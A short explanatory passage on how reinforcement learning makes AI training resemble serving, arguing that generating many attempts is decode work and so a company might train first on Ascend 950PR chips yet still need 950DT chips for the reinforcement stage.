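Training is becoming more like serving. After learning from text, a model goes through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The model has to generate many attempts at each task, which Patel and colleagues say takes most of the computing power at this stage. Generating these attempts is decode work, so a company could do the first stage of training on Ascend 950PRs and still need scarce 950DTs for the second.
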